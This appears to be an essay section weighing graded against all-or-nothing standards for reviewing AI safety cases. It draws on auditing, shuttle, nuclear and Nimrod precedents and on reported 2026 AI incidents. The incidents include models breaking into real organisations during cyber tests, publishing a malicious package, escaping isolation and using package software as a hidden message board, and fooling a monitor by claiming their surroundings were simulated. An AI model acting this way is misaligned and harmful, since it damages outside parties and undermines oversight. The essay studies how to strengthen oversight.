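An auditor who cannot count the goods in one of a company's warehouses must first look for other evidence, such as later sales records. If that fails, the auditor may give a qualified opinion that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the missing count. If a fire has destroyed most of the company's records, the auditor disclaims, which means giving no opinion. This differs from an adverse opinion, in which the auditor concludes that the accounts are wrong.

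Auditors also consider why the evidence is missing. If managers refuse access and the possible effects are widespread, international standards require the auditor to resign where that is practical and legal.

An auditor can report degrees of doubt, but the people who read the report may apply an all-or-nothing rule. The American securities regulator generally accepts a listed company's annual accounts only if the auditor's opinion is unqualified. A company missing an inventory count at one warehouse can therefore fail the requirement, even though the auditor's doubt is limited to that warehouse. The rule works because companies can nearly always produce the evidence when they have to.

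The amount of work behind an opinion also varies. In a full audit, the auditor seeks reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, and states the conclusion positively. In a review, the auditor does much less, mostly asking questions and analysing figures, and gives only limited assurance. The auditor then states the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. An AI evaluator who searches briefly for dangerous abilities and reports finding none gives something like limited assurance, which readers may mistake for a stronger assurance.

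### Grades for AI audits

Reviewers could use the same types of opinion for AI safety cases. In the cyber case, missing trials with human novices would leave doubt about one kind of attacker, so a reviewer might give a qualified opinion. If nobody knows whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the doubt affects nearly every result, and the reviewer would have to disclaim an opinion. The DeepMind reviewers did something close to this when they declined to assess confidence.

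METR's May 2026 verdict on Anthropic's February report resembles American audits of large listed companies, in which auditors give one opinion on the accounts and another on the controls meant to keep them accurate. A company can have accurate accounts and poor controls. Similarly, an AI reviewer could report that a model's risk is probably low but that the company's methods would not have revealed a high risk.

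*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Like reasonable and limited assurance, these levels describe how closely the auditor looked, so a company could get a bad result at any level. Such labels would help readers of METR's reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their work relatively lightweight, while METR had extensive non-public data for the reviews it published 16 days later.

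Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of auditing and verification for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can say that a figure is wrong because accountants have agreed how to calculate it. An AI auditor who gave an "unqualified" opinion today would be presenting a personal judgement as if it rested on similar agreed standards. This objection applies less to a disclaimer, since an auditor can recognise that evidence is inadequate without knowing exactly what would be adequate.

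An opinion is also worth less if the auditor is not independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

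This criticism does not show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR has repeatedly published objections to Anthropic's reasoning. But independence matters more when outsiders cannot see the evidence. Someone who distrusts METR can check its criticism of the staff survey, because the wording of the answers is public, but not its reading of the evidence that Anthropic redacted in November.

### Whether companies act on the findings

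The largest study of companies' responses is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Its researchers collected 449 evaluations of frontier models by government institutes, academics and independent organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. From 1,120 findings, they picked out 211 that reported a credible safety hazard in an identifiable company's model or practices. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

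The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company publicly linked to the finding. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of these involved binding action.

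The 86% overstates how often companies do nothing. A company may fix a problem quietly, especially if describing it would help attackers, or fix it in the next model without crediting the evaluator. It may also have good reasons to think the finding is mistaken. But an outsider cannot tell a quiet repair from no repair, so a later reviewer cannot count either as evidence of safety.

Anthropic responded more visibly to METR, revising its reports during the reviews. In March 2026, its revisions led METR to drop two significant problems and six minor ones. Some of these changes only corrected the written argument, which is useful but does not make a model safer. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that people working under time pressure, or using AI to write documents, can produce a coherent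 safety case without understanding the system. A company could therefore answer every objection on a reviewer's list and still not know whether its model is dangerous. The researchers suggest testing the decision-makers, for instance by asking them to predict how the system would behave and to say what they do not understand.

The Belfer Center's researchers recommend formal procedures, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and transport, for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. These would matter most under a graded standard, because a reviewer may accept a gap, expecting the company to close it later. Without a deadline and a follow-up check, a company that already has approval has much less reason to do the remaining work.

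## Which standard makes fewer and less costly mistakes

A standard tracks risk well if reviewers who follow it accept safe systems and reject dangerous ones, and if any probabilities they state match what later happens. An all-or-nothing standard produces no probabilities, so only the first two tests apply to it. Doing better on one of those tests can mean doing worse on the other. For example, a reviewer who rejected every system would never approve a dangerous one, but would also reject all the safe ones.

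Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, 50 of them dangerous, and reviewers could follow any of three rules. The error rates are invented. Each rejected safe system counts as a loss of 1, and each accepted dangerous one as a loss of L.

| Rule | Safe systems rejected | Dangerous systems accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 285 | 5 | 285 + 5L |
| Graded, well calibrated | 95 | 5 | 95 + 5L |
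| Graded, overconfident | 60 | 15 | 60 + 15L |

The well-calibrated rule accepts no more dangerous systems than the all-or-nothing rule and rejects 190 fewer safe ones, so it is better whatever L is. But reviewers may be too optimistic, especially if they work for the developer. The overconfident rule beats the all-or-nothing rule only while

60 + 15L < 285 + 5L, so L < 22.5

The next table gives the total costs for three values of L and adds the cost of rejecting all 1,000 systems.

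| L | All-or-nothing | Well calibrated | Overconfident | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 335 | 145 | 210 | 950 |
| 100 | 785 | 595 | 1,560 | 950 |
| 1,000 | 5,285 | 5,095 | 15,060 | 950 |

When L is 1,000, meaning one dangerous release is as bad as 1,000 unnecessary rejections, rejecting every system does the least total harm. The well-calibrated rule accepts 860 systems, of which about 0.6% are dangerous, and that is too many at this value of L. Reviewers with accurate probabilities would therefore require more confidence and so reject more safe systems. As a result, a graded rule loses much of its advantage for catastrophic risks.

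The limit of 22.5 depends on several assumptions. If only 5 of the 1,000 systems were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, the limit would rise to about 236. If rejected developers could usually run the missing test and reapply, so that a rejection did only a tenth as much harm, it would fall to 2.25. The example treats all dangerous systems as equally bad and assumes that the choice of rule does not change how developers behave. Most importantly, it assumes that the all-or-nothing rule catches 90% of dangerous systems, which would be false if the list of required evidence omitted an important hazard.

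Nobody knows the real error rates for AI. Older industries at least have records of what people claimed and what happened afterwards.

### The space shuttle

The NASA managers whose numbers Bloomfield and Rushby criticise put the risk of losing a shuttle far lower than NASA's working engineers did. Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found estimates ranging from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight.

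If the risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, NASA could have launched one every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one. It lost two in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights would have been 39% if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, but about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

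The managers could have known before the accident that their figure was implausible. A safety officer told Feynman that 121 of about 2,900 earlier rocket launches had failed, or about 1 in 24, and that special care might bring the rate somewhat below 1 in 100. His estimate shows that a graded method can work when people start from a relevant record of failures.

NASA also had a strict rule. In 1985, after a booster seal had eroded badly, officials placed a constraint on further launches until someone resolved the problem. The manager of the booster project, who was also responsible for keeping the boosters on schedule, then waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last. Managers at NASA got round both numbers and a fixed requirement, although supporters of fixed requirements often argue that managers find them harder to evade.

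An honest estimate of 1 in 100 might not have grounded the shuttle either, since NASA resumed launches in 1988 and kept flying it until 2011. But with that estimate, the crew and the public would have known what risk they were accepting.

### Nuclear reactors

The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a reactor's core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one core melt. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, have melted the cores of five reactors.

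If the study's figure had applied to every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 8%, so the true risk was probably higher, perhaps three to five times the study's figure. But the study examined only two American plants, and Chernobyl's design was very different. American reactors have had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the study's rate implied about a 22% chance of at least one. Even the worldwide discrepancy is much smaller than the error of NASA's managers, who underestimated the shuttle's rate of loss by a factor of about 1,500.

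The study was more useful for finding weak points. American regulators required plants to withstand a fixed list of accidents and had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault. A valve then stuck open, and the operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The graded assessment had identified a danger that the regulators underrated.

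Both graded and all-or-nothing standards could have missed the danger at Fukushima. The plant's owner had prepared for a tsunami about 6 metres high, but one of about 14 metres hit the plant and disabled most of the backup generators together. Any calculation that treated the generators' failures as independent would have greatly underestimated the risk. The plant would also have passed a checklist that only required it to have flood protection.

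### The Nimrod aircraft

In 2006, a British military patrol aircraft called a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence already had a completed safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the contractor, BAE Systems, had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified when it presented the work as finished. Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years.

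The fire probably started where leaking fuel met a hot air duct. The safety case covered that part of the aircraft but rated the potential for fuel leaks as "improbable", although fault records showed about 40 leaks a year across the fleet. The rating was a graded judgement that someone could have checked against those records.

A strict reviewer who saw how many hazards were still open would have rejected the Nimrod safety case. But it would have passed a rule that required only a completed safety case, and Haddon-Cave concluded that preparing it had become a paperwork exercise. The Nimrod is poor evidence for choosing one standard over the other, because both depended on someone reading the evidence behind the document.

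### Unverified isolation in AI tests

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity tests and discovered that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had left a connection open. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January.

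The models ran without their usual safeguards so that Anthropic could measure their capabilities. This was safe only if the test environment was isolated, and neither company had checked that properly.

An all-or-nothing rule would have caught the error if it had required someone to test every route to the internet, a check Anthropic lists among the measures that would have helped. Requiring only an isolated environment would not have caught it, because both companies believed they had one.

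A reviewer using a graded standard might have assigned 99% confidence to the isolation and moved on, since a 1% doubt hardly changes an overall score. The reviewer should have weighed that doubt against the work needed to remove it. If a check takes an hour and has a 1% chance of preventing a break-in, it is worthwhile whenever a break-in would do more harm than losing 100 hours of work. But a reviewer can make this comparison only after considering that the isolation might fail.

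The soundness-first standard is best suited to catching this error because it requires developers to write down and support each side condition. They would probably have noticed that their only evidence of isolation was each other's assumptions. But they would have needed to apply the standard to the tests, and most AI safety cases are about releasing a model.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that it had tested and validated the isolated environment from which its models escaped in July. The models found previously unknown flaws in software that the environment used to install packages. Staff could truthfully have marked the isolation as tested, although the tests had not shown that it would hold against models this capable.

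OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw a model reach the internet without permission. In early July, heavy activity by the models crashed the package software. Security staff rebuilt it and testing resumed, but by 8 July the models had regained internet access. Under Assurance 2.0, the May observation was a defeater, so the claim that the models were isolated should have counted as unsupported until someone resolved the defeater. A strict rule could also have required a halt after any escape, and a reviewer using a graded standard should have become much less confident. None of these standards could have worked without better communication, because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the models had been using the software as a message board.

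No check for isolation would have prevented the AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. They were relying on the model to leave outsiders alone.

Anthropic had also overestimated how much its tests revealed about the models' behaviour. In July, it described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but it withdrew that explanation in September after finding that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. A fixed list could not have included a test that nobody had thought of,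 and a numerical score would also have missed the gap unless reviewers had allowed for unknown ones.

One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the system flagged about half of them. Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the monitor as if they were independent would have greatly understated the risk.

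### Earlier ratings and later incidents

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the overall risk from misalignment in its Mythos Preview model as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It described errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, but did not rate them as a significant safety risk at that level of capability. When it was published, nobody at the company had noticed the January break-in.

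Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the same "very low" rating in June. The summary of that model's documentation first called the risk "low", but Anthropic corrected this on 25 June to match the detailed assessment. In August, the company raised its rating to "low". It later said the incidents had made it less certain, though it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

These break-ins do not prove that the earlier ratings were wrong, because the ratings concerned catastrophes and the damage was much smaller. The size of the revision is also impossible to determine. If "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%, Anthropic's estimate rose tenfold, but if they meant 0.5% and 1%, it only doubled. Raising the estimate was sensible, since evidence that a company's checks can fail is a reason to doubt its other conclusions. Under an all-or-nothing standard, Anthropic could record such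 a change only if the new doubt were serious enough to reverse the decision.

Two other ratings in the August report show how much a one-word rating can leave out. According to commentary on a personal blog, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also revised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. People had again accepted a side condition, that a safeguard was working, without adequate checks. For automated research, the rating stayed at "low" although the evidence had become weaker. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

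OpenAI's record is harder to judge. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) rated the company's new models High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, and stated that safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. An earlier version reported that in tests the models could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. Within days, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in does not directly contradict the rating, because a different, internal model carried out most of the attack and the usual safeguards were off. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models, reproduced one of the exploits and copied private data. Tests of a model working alone are weak evidence of what it can do with help from a stronger one.

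An outside forecast came closer to what happened. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. The July incident fits that warning fairly well, although people at OpenAI had started the agents themselves. The forecast deserves only modest credit, because "plausibly" would also have been compatible with a summer in which no incident occurred.

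### How people respond to each rule

The comparison of 1,000 systems assumed that people apply the rules as written. Suppose instead that managers waive one in five rejections under the all-or-nothing rule and can't tell which systems are safe. The number of rejected safe systems falls from 285 to 228, and the number of accepted dangerous ones rises from 5 to 14. The overconfident graded rule accepts 15 dangerous systems but rejects only 60 safe ones, so it now costs less whenever L is below 168. A strict rule with frequent waivers can therefore reject many more safe systems than a graded rule while accepting almost as many dangerous ones.

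Besides encouraging box-ticking, required lists can give engineers a reason not to look for problems or record them, if one recorded problem can block approval. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A company that expected to lose its approval over anything it found would be less willing to search so widely. A regulator can weaken this incentive by requiring searches and punishing concealment more severely than the problems themselves.

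Graded scoring encourages developers to make small adjustments to their confidence figures. Suppose a safety argument needs seven independent claims, each with 95% confidence, and approval requires 80% overall. The product is about 70%, so the case fails. If the developer raises each figure to 97%, the case passes with about 81%, and a reviewer would struggle to prove that any of the changes was dishonest. One warning sign would be many cases just above the threshold and hardly any just below it.

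Developers can also adjust the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the model is obviously risky. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise they wouldn't dare to write strict ones, but he wants them to need much stronger reasons, especially when a release is pending. This is a good argument for giving an outsider control over changes, and it applies equally to lists of requirements, which a company can shorten as easily as it can change a threshold.

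The soundness-first standard also has a weakness, because reviewers must decide when a doubt is small enough to accept. A developer under pressure could label a serious gap a minor residual doubt. Later reviewers could still see the gap if the developer published the label.

### What records would allow a fair comparison

Besides reviewers' forecasts about drills and safeguards, researchers would need developers to publish, before release, numerical estimates of how likely certain events are, and someone would have to be able to confirm later whether those events happened. For example, a developer might estimate a 2% chance that a model gains unauthorised access to an outside system during testing this year.

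The choice of scoring method matters when events are rare. Over the shuttle's 135 flights, the Brier score is almost the same for an estimated loss rate of 1 in 100 (0.0146) as for 1 in 100,000 (0.0148). A logarithmic score separates the two estimates clearly because it depends on how probable each one made the actual record, and two losses in 135 flights were about 260,000 times more probable at 1 in 100.

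The record of approvals would also have to be long. In the example of 1,000 systems, about 0.6% of the systems that well-calibrated reviewers accept are dangerous, compared with 1.7% for overconfident reviewers. After 30 approvals, the well-calibrated group would have accepted no dangerous systems 84% of the time, and the overconfident group 61% of the time. Near misses and failures of individual safeguards are much more common than disasters, so researchers could learn more from those.

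They would also need the reasons for every decision, including missing evidence, waivers and changes to thresholds. Voluntary reviews may give a misleading sample. METR let companies withdraw silently from its early 2026 assessment until they approved the use of their private information, and tried not to invite comparisons between them. This helped persuade four large developers to take part, but it would not suit a study of which standard leads to more mistakes.

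Mistaken rejections are also hard to identify, because if nobody uses a model, there is no record of whether it was safe. Researchers could retest rejected models later with better methods, or study borderline models in small, closely monitored releases where the possible harm is limited.

An experiment could provide some of the missing figures sooner. Researchers could plant serious flaws in some safety cases and give the whole set to separate groups of reviewers, each using one of the three standards. They could count how many flawed cases each group accepted and how many sound ones it rejected. To simulate commercial pressure, they could pay the cases' writers for each approval and let them revise their evidence after learning which standard applies.
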